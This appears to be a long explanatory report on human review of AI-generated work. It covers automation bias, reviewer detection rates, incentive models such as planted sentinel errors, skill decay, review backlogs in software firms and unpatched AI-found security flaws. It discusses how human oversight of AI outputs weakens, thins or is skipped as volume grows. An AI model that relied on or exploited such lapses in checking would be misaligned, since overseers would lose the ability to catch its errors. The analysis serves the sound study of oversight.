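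One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that this takes time and effort, and for long tasks the extra work defeats the purpose of delegating. A radiologist can rate a scan in a minute before looking at the AI's rating, but an analyst who has to write a market report before reading the AI's has saved no time. The remedy also doesn't protect people completely. CORA's users all answered first, but of the 48 who were right when CORA was wrong, 17 still gave up their answer.

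An AI's explanations do not reliably help people catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave visual explanations to clinicians who were receiving biased AI advice, and the explanations did not undo the damage. Feigh mentions a study in which the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation is useful when it lets people check the answer, which few explanations do. For example, a reviewer can confirm a sales figure in seconds from a link to the exact table behind it, while a paragraph about why the figure is plausible adds reading without confirming the figure.

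Showing people what the AI did seems more promising than showing them only its reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a system whose tool use physicians could inspect with one that showed only its reasoning. Physicians using the inspectable system were less likely to trust it when it was wrong and less likely to distrust it when it was right.

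Another approach is to direct people's attention to the doubtful parts, but this depends on the AI knowing which parts are doubtful. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to a person. On one dataset it filled in 96% of the answers itself, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Across all the questions, people's accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding the AI's uncertain predictions altogether reduced the total harm from automation bias but led people to miss more of the conditions they were looking for.

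The most reliable remedy may be to make hidden errors visible. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had no trouble with code that failed its checks, so adding another automatic test may raise q more than asking them to concentrate harder. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), a study with 180 participants, found that paying people for independent judgement can also help.

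### How many severe errors remain?

If an AI makes a severe error in 1% of its outputs, as in the earlier cost example, 10,000 outputs contain 100 severe errors. A reviewer who catches a share q of them misses 100 × (1 − q). Experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 44%, and at that rate 56 errors would remain. The table compares this with other catch rates.

| Reviewers and what they were checking | Detection rate (q) | Severe errors left in 10,000 outputs |
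|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the earlier example | 80% | 20 |
| Radiologists, missing words in reports | 61.8% | 38 |
| Clinicians, omissions | 50.4% | 50 |
| Experts, errors in ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 56 |
| Physicians, wrong answers from CORA | 34% | 66 |
| Online workers, wrong answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 79 |

The last two rates measure how often people ended up with the right answer, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. None of the rates measures how often people catch severe errors specifically, and reviewers may catch more of those if they are more obvious.

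However, about a quarter of the outputs the *EduPanel* experts saw had errors. The results on rare targets suggest that the experts would miss a larger share of errors if only 1% of outputs had them. If they still objected to 10% of correct outputs, then in a batch of 10,000 they would flag 990 good outputs along with the 44 bad ones. Whoever handled the flags would find a real error in only about one out of 24, and could easily start ignoring them.

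In the earlier example, where q was 80%, AI with review was the cheapest choice when a severe error cost between $10,750 and $275,000. With q at 44%, that range shrinks to between about $19,500 and $60,000. If q falls below about 21%, AI with review is never the cheapest choice. Skipping the review is cheaper when a severe error costs less than about $40,000, and having a person do the task is cheaper when it costs more.

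## Why do reviewers check less as AI becomes more reliable?

Reviewers' success at catching errors depends on effort as well as skill, and at work they largely decide for themselves how much effort to make. Suppose an employee reviews 50 AI-written contracts a week. If one in ten contains an error, the employee will find about five errors a week by reading carefully. If only one in 1,000 contains an error, the same careful reading will find about one every 20 weeks. The manager sees a stack of approved contracts whether the employee reads carefully or skims, so even someone with perfect concentration has good reason to skim.

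### The contracting paradox

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that as AI errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people checking properly rises sharply. A firm may then limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Any of these can be rational even when a careful person working with the best AI would produce better results.

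Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, offer a version simple enough to work through by hand. The AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the firm can't observe. In the simplest case the detection rate q equals e, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. If the firm pays B for every correct output, the reviewer expects to gain:

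B × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the expected payment at a rate of pB and the cost at a rate of e. The reviewer stops where the two rates are equal, at e = pB. To have half of the errors caught, the firm needs e = 0.5, so it must pay B = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate (p) | Payment per correct output (B) | Chance of being paid without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 90% |
| 1% | 50 | 99% |
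| 0.1% | 500 | 99.9% |

The effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per output, and in the last row the firm pays about 4,000 times that amount. Most of the money does nothing to encourage checking, because a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects nearly all of it.

To see why a firm might prefer worse AI, suppose each error that gets through costs it 10,000, which is 20,000 times the cost of a full-effort review. The table shows the cheapest arrangement if the firm can pay only for correct outputs.

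| AI error rate (p) | Cheapest arrangement | Pay plus expected loss, per output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pay 10; the reviewer catches every error | 10 |
| 1% | Pay 50; the reviewer catches half | About 100 |
| 0.1% | No review | 10 |

This firm would rather have AI that is wrong 10% of the time than 1%. Better AI saves the firm money only once the error rate falls below 0.1%, and by then the firm no longer pays for any review.

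Checking less is sometimes the right choice, though. A reviewer who bore the whole loss L would choose e = pL, which also falls once errors are rare enough. With L at 10,000, it starts to fall when p drops below 1 in 10,000. But an employee's stake is usually far smaller than L, so their effort starts to fall much too early.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) reach a more optimistic result with a model in which people can use the time they save to take on more projects. If people judge the AI's ability accurately, better AI always raises their combined output. Output can fall if they overestimate the AI and reduce their own effort too much. Even when workers judge the AI accurately, the firm may not maximize its profit, because it pays for the AI and the workers ignore that cost.

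### Can a cleverer payment rule help?

Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work has this problem, including random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, as in the example, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For all other rules that reward accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), assuming the reviewer doesn't mind risk.

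The second result is much milder than the first, because when p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but log(1/p) only triples. The proof also requires a single rule to work at every error rate, so it doesn't rule out a scheme designed for a known p. For instance, if p is 0.1%, the firm could pay 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs that contains no errors. The reviewer in the example would again choose e = 0.5, and the firm would pay an average of 0.50 per output instead of 500.

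That scheme would be fragile. If the AI improved to one error in 10,000 and the rule stayed the same, the reviewer's effort would fall from 0.5 to less than 0.08. Firms also seldom know p when errors are rare. To decide whether to pay, the firm would also have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which is the reviewer's job.

Fines would work too, but the model doesn't allow negative pay. With p at 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each missed error would produce e = 0.5, and the reviewer would lose only 0.25 per output in fines on average. But if the effort on one output is worth $20, each fine would be $80,000, which few employees could pay.

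A more practical option is to pay the reviewer a bonus for each AI error they catch. The theorem doesn't cover this, because the bonus depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on whether the finished work is right. A bonus of 500 per catch would give e = 0.5 and cost the firm 0.25 per output on average. But the reviewer would earn it only once in 2,000 outputs, and many people would put little effort into earning a bonus that rare.

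### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose making errors less rare by planting some. A *sentinel task* is a task with a known, planted error. If a share s of the outputs are sentinel tasks and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each one corrected, the reviewer chooses:

e = s × b

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate p. With planted errors in 5% of outputs and a bonus of 10 for catching one, effort is 0.5 whether the AI fails once in ten outputs or once in a million. The bonuses cost the firm an average of 0.25 per output, the same as bonuses for catching natural errors, but the reviewer now earns 10 once in every 40 outputs.

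This works only if reviewers can't tell which outputs are plants without checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make plants. The firm can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that somebody has already corrected, which look natural but are limited in number. For numerical answers, the size of the error also matters, because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small error and a careless reviewer may notice a large one.

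If reviewers can sometimes tell which outputs are planted, they have less incentive to check the rest, but they still have some. Suppose they get better at guessing, so that they see a 4% chance that an ordinary output is planted, rather than 5%. Their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can spot every planted output at a glance, they have no reason to check anything else.

Planted errors that mimic severe failures are harder to design, because a firm may have few or no past examples to reuse. It would have to invent some, and reviewers might learn to look for the invented kinds of error and miss others. A high score on planted errors would then overstate q for the failures that matter most.

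Plants also cost money. Using GDPval's averages, a review costs $86, and paying a professional to do the task and establish the right answer costs $361. If 5% of outputs are plants, reviewing them adds about $5 to the cost of each real output, and making them adds $19 if the firm uses each plant once. Sharing each plant among ten reviewers cuts the total from about $24 to $6. The firm also has to keep a record of its plants and remove any that reviewers miss, so that it doesn't put its own errors into use.

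In experiments with survey data and protein data, Yin and colleagues found that their method reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. But the reviewers were simulated, with their effort set by the formula, so the savings depend on real people responding in a similar way. The method still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected.

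### Do people respond to incentives this way?

There is fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI seems likely to be right. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people worked less hard on a claim when the AI was confident about it. This result and the earlier finding that recruiters with more accurate AI spent less time on each résumé both fit the model. But neither shows that people weighed effort against reward, since they may simply have trusted the AI.

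The evidence on pay is less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The bonus didn't improve overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the AI. The contracting paradox could explain this for raters who had AI help, but the bonus also didn't help raters working alone, whose accuracy depended entirely on their own work. Perhaps they were already trying hard and lacked the skill or information to do better, in which case no payment rule would have helped much.

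A more targeted bonus may work better. Holstein and colleagues, who found some benefit from paying for independent judgement, tested a design that added £0.06 only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. This directs effort to the cases where p is high.

Bastani and Cachon similarly recommend, according to Wharton, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything. This could save money. Under the formula with e = 0.5, a firm must pay 50 per correct output if its AI is wrong on 1% of outputs and nobody can tell which. If all the errors fall within a recognisable 5% of tasks, p is 20% on those tasks, and the firm pays 2.5 per correct output there and nothing elsewhere. However, on one of two benchmarks, the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were no better than older ones at predicting their own failures.

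Cachon also argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that making inspection faster or easier will help. In the simple model, a tool that halved the cost of effort would halve the payment needed.

Concern about the outcome, such as a doctor's wish not to harm a patient, enters the formula in the same way as pay, because skipping a check causes harm only if the AI has made an error. If p falls by 90%, so does the expected harm from skipping a check. Pride in being thorough and fear that a colleague will notice a skipped check don't weaken in this way, because they depend on whether the reviewer checks, whether or not the AI has made an error. Professions where these motives are well established may therefore keep checking for longer than the models predict.

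There seems to be no direct evidence that firms will choose less reliable AI to keep their reviewers checking its work, which is the paradox's most striking claim. Firms may well limit AI or drop human review, but they could do either for many other reasons.

### When workers decide whether to delegate

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer must use the AI's output. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers can also do the task by hand, and they redo it by hand if they find an AI error. Delegating brings a worker the same gain or loss on every task, so the best choice is to delegate either every task or none. A tiny difference in ability can switch the best choice from one to the other.

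In their illustrative case, the AI gets 65% of tasks right, so p is 35%, and the worker gets 75% right by hand. A success gains the worker 8 and the firm 14, while a failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The firm also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. The table uses these figures for workers who all have an H of 1.2 and differ only in how good they are at checking.

| Share of AI errors the worker would catch (q) | Worker's best choice | Worker's value to the firm |
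|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | Work by hand | 7.14 |
| 25.9% | Delegate and check | 6.45 |
| 36.8% | Delegate and check | 7.14 |
| 44.6% | Delegate and check | 7.65 |

The second worker is slightly better at checking than the first but worth 10% less to the firm. Delegation is just worthwhile for a worker who can catch 25.9% of errors, because the worker saves effort and bears only part of the loss L. The firm gains from delegation only if the worker catches more than about 37% of errors.

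People who are bad at checking may skip it. Delegating without checking saves them H but lowers their chance of success by ten percentage points, an average loss to them of 1.4. A poor checker with an H of 1.3 therefore works by hand and is worth about 7.1 to the firm, while one with an H of 1.5 delegates everything unchecked and is worth 4.9.

Better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's average loss from delegating without checking is only 0.7. A poor checker with an H of 1.2, who used to work by hand, now delegates without checking. The firm gets less accurate work as a result, and the worker's value to it falls from 7.14 to 6.2.

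One remedy is to pay workers directly for checking. Huang and colleagues find that more workers then check what they delegate, provided that the firm can observe the effort. This can be hard, because a log can show that someone had a document open for an hour but not that they read it critically. Training workers to check also helps. In Huang and colleagues' example, bringing a worker up to the firm's standard usually costs less with this training than with training to work faster, though they assume that equal improvements in the two skills cost the same.

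The sharp jumps come partly from assuming that every delegated task brings the same benefit. If delegating becomes steadily more awkward as workers hand over a larger share of the work, they delegate some tasks and keep others, and the change is smoother, but workers who check poorly still delegate too much.

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from radiology data, but they don't present this as a test of the model. In their worked example, one clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 right with AI, while the AI alone got 14 right. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but a difference of one case would change that figure a lot. To test the model, researchers would need to watch many workers choose freely whether to delegate, and see whether those with similar checking skills split sharply into different ways of working.

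### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who stop checking may also lose the ability to do it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that keeps people partly involved in work the AI does better, so that they can take over when it fails. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, builds on their work to calculate how much involvement is needed to keep skill constant. People learn at a rate k from the AI failures they deal with, and their skill fades at a rate g when they leave cases to the AI. If they work on a share x of the cases, learning balances forgetting when k × p × x = g × (1 − x), which gives:

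x = g/(kp + g)

As AI fails less often, people must work on a larger share of cases to stay competent, because they get fewer failures to learn from but forget just as fast. Bauer sets the AI's failure rate at 30% for software development and finds that people must work on 75% of cases. For radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, the share is 92%. If radiology AI improved until it failed 1% of the time, the same formula would give 99%, leaving almost nothing to delegate.

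These percentages shouldn't guide staffing plans. Bauer chose the learning and forgetting rates to roughly fit published evidence rather than estimating them. More importantly, the formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan without AI and later finds out the diagnosis presumably learns something whether or not the AI would have been wrong. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. If it teaches just as much, the figure is 53% and no longer depends on p.

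The formula also covers only what is needed to preserve skill, which a firm may not want to pay for. In the model by Singh and colleagues, more reliable AI can lead a firm to choose more or less human involvement. Involvement can be highest at intermediate reliability, because a firm needs no human fallback for a system that never fails and gains little from using one that fails constantly. Firms also have less reason to preserve skills that employees can take to a competitor, unless the chance to build those skills attracts good employees.

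The evidence that using AI can weaken skills is stronger than the evidence that more reliable AI weakens them faster. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall.

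Singh and colleagues also cite a study in which high school students solved more practice problems with an unrestricted AI tutor, but after it was taken away, they scored lower than classmates who had never used it. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library were not much faster on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided. The people in both studies were still learning, so the results are better evidence of failing to acquire a skill than of losing one.

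*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three survey waves and found that their confidence in solving difficult problems unaided fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. This drop doesn't show that their skills declined, because some participants may just have become more realistic about their abilities.

Bauer predicts that unaided performance will decline fastest in the occupations where AI fails least, but nobody seems to have tested this. A firm could collect some of the evidence by occasionally having people work without AI and recording how well they do. Wharton, in its discussion, recommends periods of work without AI to maintain people's skills.

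## What happens when AI produces more work than people can review?

Reviewers who check every draft carefully can finish only a limited number a day. When AI produces drafts faster than that, the unreviewed ones pile up, and a small increase in the number produced can cause a long delay.

### How a review queue grows

Suppose a team can review 10 drafts a day on average. Drafts arrive at random moments, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average number of days from submission to the end of the review is:

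1/(capacity − arrivals)

With 8 arrivals a day, that is half a day. With 9.5, it is two days.

| Drafts arriving per day | Average time until the review is finished | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Grows by 2 a day |

The delay rises so steeply because reviewers who run out of drafts in the morning can't save those idle hours for when ten drafts arrive in the afternoon. A team that receives 8 drafts a day has enough slack to clear such a pile quickly, but at 9.5 a day it has only a quarter as much. At 12 a day it has no slack, and after a working year of 250 days the backlog is 500 drafts, or 50 days' work.

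Worse drafts lengthen the wait for review, just as more drafts do. Suppose 7 new drafts arrive each day, and reviewers ask for changes to 13% of the drafts they read and review those again later. A draft then spends about 0.6 days in the queue in total, not counting the time its author takes to correct it. If reviewers ask for changes to 25%, the total rises to two days with no extra new drafts. If they still asked for changes to only 13%, the number of new drafts would have to rise by 17% to cause the same delay.

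In practice, backlogs seldom grow forever, because people respond to them. A firm can assign more reviewers or let some drafts skip review, and reviewers can read faster or approve drafts unread. Software is the best field for studying which of these happens, because programmers' tools record when each change was submitted, reviewed and released.

### Much more code, a little more software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. They could follow a piece of work from the first lines of code, through the pull request (a proposed change that a colleague reviews), to the finished task.

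The study used difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm adopts AI agents and its pull requests rise from 100 to 150 a month, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 115. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, 50 minus 15, or 35 pull requests a month. Because firms adopted agents at different times, a firm that adopted late could serve as a comparison for one that adopted early.

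The method assumes that the firms would have grown at similar rates without AI. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because a firm's adoption date depends partly on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting large projects.

An August 2026 version of the paper used data on 718 firms up to March. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a revision dated November 14, which covers 655 firms up to August. The review figures for the earlier version come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article.

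| Change after firms adopted AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Finished tasks | No measurable rise | +14%, borderline significant |

(The two versions may not measure review time in exactly the same way.)

The last row shows the important revision. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks, but their new estimate is above that limit. The extra five months may explain the change, since firms had more practice and better agents by then, but the set of firms also changed. The new estimate is still only about a third as large as the rise in lines of code, so the basic finding still holds, but is weaker.

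*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a larger gap among developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The paper also found that the number of new apps had risen moderately across four app marketplaces, but total use had not risen.

They explain the gap with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more AI effort is worthless without more human effort to match it. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, the standard formula is:

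output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of coding, H is the human work around it, and both start at 1. If coding rises by 180%, A becomes 2.8 and output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. If coding rose by 180% and people also did their part 20% faster, output would rise by 47%. These figures assume equal weights and would change with different ones, but with an elasticity this low, the slower stage limits output whatever the weights.

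### More drafts or worse drafts?

The number of pull requests doesn't fully explain the delays. A higher number would make each one wait longer for a reviewer without changing the review itself, but Chen and Stratton found that the review changed too. In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back rose from 13% to 25%, while the average size of pull requests stayed the same. In the November version, pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 59% longer once it began.

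The obvious explanation is that AI's drafts need more repair, but reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's firm began to require senior approval for such code. The distinction matters to managers because a firm can relax a rule that proves too strict, but if the drafts are worse, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself", according to the paper.

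Two other estimates in the November version suggest that volume still matters a great deal. Firms' total review labour rose by 43% and the number of pull requests by 36%. If both estimates are right, labour per pull request rose by only about 5%, and the extra work for reviewers would come mainly from volume. Most of the extra time would then be waiting, for instance while an author responds to comments or a reviewer does something else. Part of the extra delay would come from sending drafts back.

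Developers' own accounts of quality are mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, conducted in the summer of 2026. Of those asked, 40% said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. Developers reported no clear change in how often code broke the project's conventions or lacked evidence of testing, and they said descriptions of changes had improved.

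Authors also seem to be leaving some of their own checking to reviewers. Almost half of respondents said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A programmer who writes code by hand has to understand most of it, but if the author submits an agent's code unread, the reviewer is the first person to think it through.

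At some companies, the changes are also longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. With changes twice as long, reviews could take longer even if every line were as good as before.

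### When firms review less

A company can also avoid the delay by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. After removing effects shared by all developers in a given month, He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times.

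The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, even though the share that got comments fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. People commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. That is 1.7 times as many, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers. The rest of the added pull requests got an approval without comments, an automatic review, or both. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

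Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within one or two weeks of merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Their measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and would also miss rare disasters. If one change in 20,000 caused a severe failure, the data set would contain about ten such failures, far too few to show up in the share of changes that developers reversed.

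Review has also become thinner outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The larger change was in reviewers' comments per thousand lines, which by June 2026 had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others.

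The second figure may mean that reviewers are giving AI's output attention that would otherwise go to people's own code. We can't be sure, because many developers leave no trace of using AI, so some of the "other" pull requests probably contain AI-written code too.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked about thoroughness, 47% said they now fell short of the standard they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers. Such opinions can be mistaken, as when programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed AI had sped them up. But the answers are consistent with what He and colleagues found in company records.

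### Why the results differ

He et al. found that the number of pull requests doubled, while Chen and Stratton found that finished work rose by 14%. A pull request is an intermediate product, so the doubling should be compared with the 36% rise in pull requests across the 655 firms. Nobody has published how many finished features the company with the target produced.

The gap between 36% and a doubling is still large, probably in part because people used AI to different degrees. Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool, whereas the company that doubled its output put no limit on AI spending and pressed everyone to use it. He et al. regard the doubling as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

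The firms also dealt with the extra code differently. At the 655 firms, review became slower and, judging by the number of comments, more demanding. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly there. At the company with the target, people reviewed a smaller share of the code, and work kept moving. Woodruff had expected most teams to review a smaller share too, but changed his mind after reading Chen and Stratton, though he suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

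Neither course is right for everyone, because review is worth more where L, the loss from a missed error, is larger. A company that runs its own online service can often undo a bad change within minutes, which keeps L small. If it halves the share of changes that get comments and reverses no more changes than before, its reviewers may have been preventing few serious errors. But AI reviewers may have caught the errors instead, or the code may have improved. This evidence would not justify the same policy at a company that makes heart monitors, where L is larger.

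Fewer comments also mean less learning and mentoring, which bug counts don't measure. Programmers learn how a system works by reviewing one another's changes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed.

### Security flaws waiting for a fix

AI can also create a backlog by finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, from November 2026, describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by AI. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the combined total were marked as fixed.

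Finding a software flaw is only the first step. A maintainer then has to confirm the report is right, judge how dangerous the flaw is, write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Then users have to install it. If AI makes finding flaws a hundred times faster but the other steps take as long as before, most of the gain is a longer list of reports waiting for a maintainer.

The 4% is a snapshot, and maintainers may still fix some of the other 96%. Some reports may have been recent, some fixes may not have reached the ledger, and some flaws may be too minor to be worth fixing. Monthly counts of new reports and fixes would be more useful. If maintainers fixed 20 flaws a week and received no new reports, they would need almost five years to clear 4,866.

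Code that skips review can add new faults, but the security flaws in this backlog were already in the software when AI found them. Reporting them leaves users no worse off unless the reports leak or attackers find the same flaws with similar tools. The second possibility makes delay risky, since maintainers can no longer count on hard-to-find flaws staying hidden.

Maintainers can choose which flaws to fix first. If a few hundred are dangerous and the rest are trivial, fixing the dangerous ones first removes most of the risk. But somebody has to work out which ones are dangerous, and that takes much of the same scarce expertise as fixing them.

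### A theory of the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the same imbalance to spread far beyond software. Their theory sorts work into four zones by the cost to automate a task and the cost to verify the result. The table adds an example of each zone.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Translating a program that has thorough tests | Writing a market report |
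| **Expensive to automate** | Repairing a leaking pipe | Leading a peace negotiation |

AI can safely take over the work in the top left, and people keep the work in the bottom row for now. The top right is the Runaway Risk Zone.

The theory assumes that the cost to automate falls much faster than the cost to verify. Suppose both start at $100 per task, and the cost to automate halves every year while the cost to verify falls by 5%. After five years, producing the work costs about $3 and checking it costs about $77, or 96% of the total. More and more tasks become cheap to automate but remain expensive to verify. But if the cost to verify also halved every year, it would still be half of the total after five years. The widening gap therefore follows from the assumed rates, and the theory can't be used to check whether those rates are right.

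The argument about unchecked deployment depends on a different assumption, that a firm doesn't bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose a check costs $86 and prevents an expected loss of $200, of which $50 would fall on the firm and $150 on its customers or strangers. The firm saves $36 by skipping the check, but society as a whole loses $114. Economists call the $150 an external cost. Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that pays for the check has to charge more than one that doesn't, and customers may be unable to tell which firm checks its work. This reasoning is standard, and it is sound except where the firm bears the whole cost of an error.

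Catalini and colleagues also argue that fewer people will be able to check AI's work. Juniors become experts by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, firms hire fewer juniors and later have fewer experts. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 100 experts, five retire each year, and juniors take eight years to become experts. If firms halve their hiring of juniors today, the industry will still have 100 experts in eight years. After that it will lose two or three a year, and hiring more juniors at that point will take another eight years to help.

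Some evidence supports the first part of this story. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models described few layoffs but reduced hiring. In the August version of their paper, however, Chen and Stratton found no measurable effect of AI agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but their estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10%. Neither source shows that firms are running short of experts, and it is too early for such a shortage to have appeared.

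The theory also assumes that juniors can't learn to check work in some other way. Medical students learn from old cases with known outcomes, and programmers could do the same with past failures. Such training would cost firms money, though.

Another part of the theory counts against its conclusion. When experts correct AI output, developers can use the corrections to train systems that need the experts less. Catalini and colleagues present this as a threat to the experts, but such systems could also make checking cheaper, which would slow the growth of the gap between the two costs.

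They think a glut of unchecked work is avoidable. They expect cheap AI work to lead to much more discovery and experimentation if people invest enough in better ways to verify it.

### Will human review remain the bottleneck?

The most serious objection to the theory is that AI is making work easier to check, as well as easier to produce. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) finds that the tools that send him so much code are also his best means of keeping up with it. He has AI agents sort through batches of incoming pull requests on his open-source projects. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues also expect AI to relieve the human bottlenecks as it improves.

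Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton of software output over five years. Output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Five-year simulations of AI deserve little trust as forecasts, but the difference between the two results shows how much a firm might gain from faster review.

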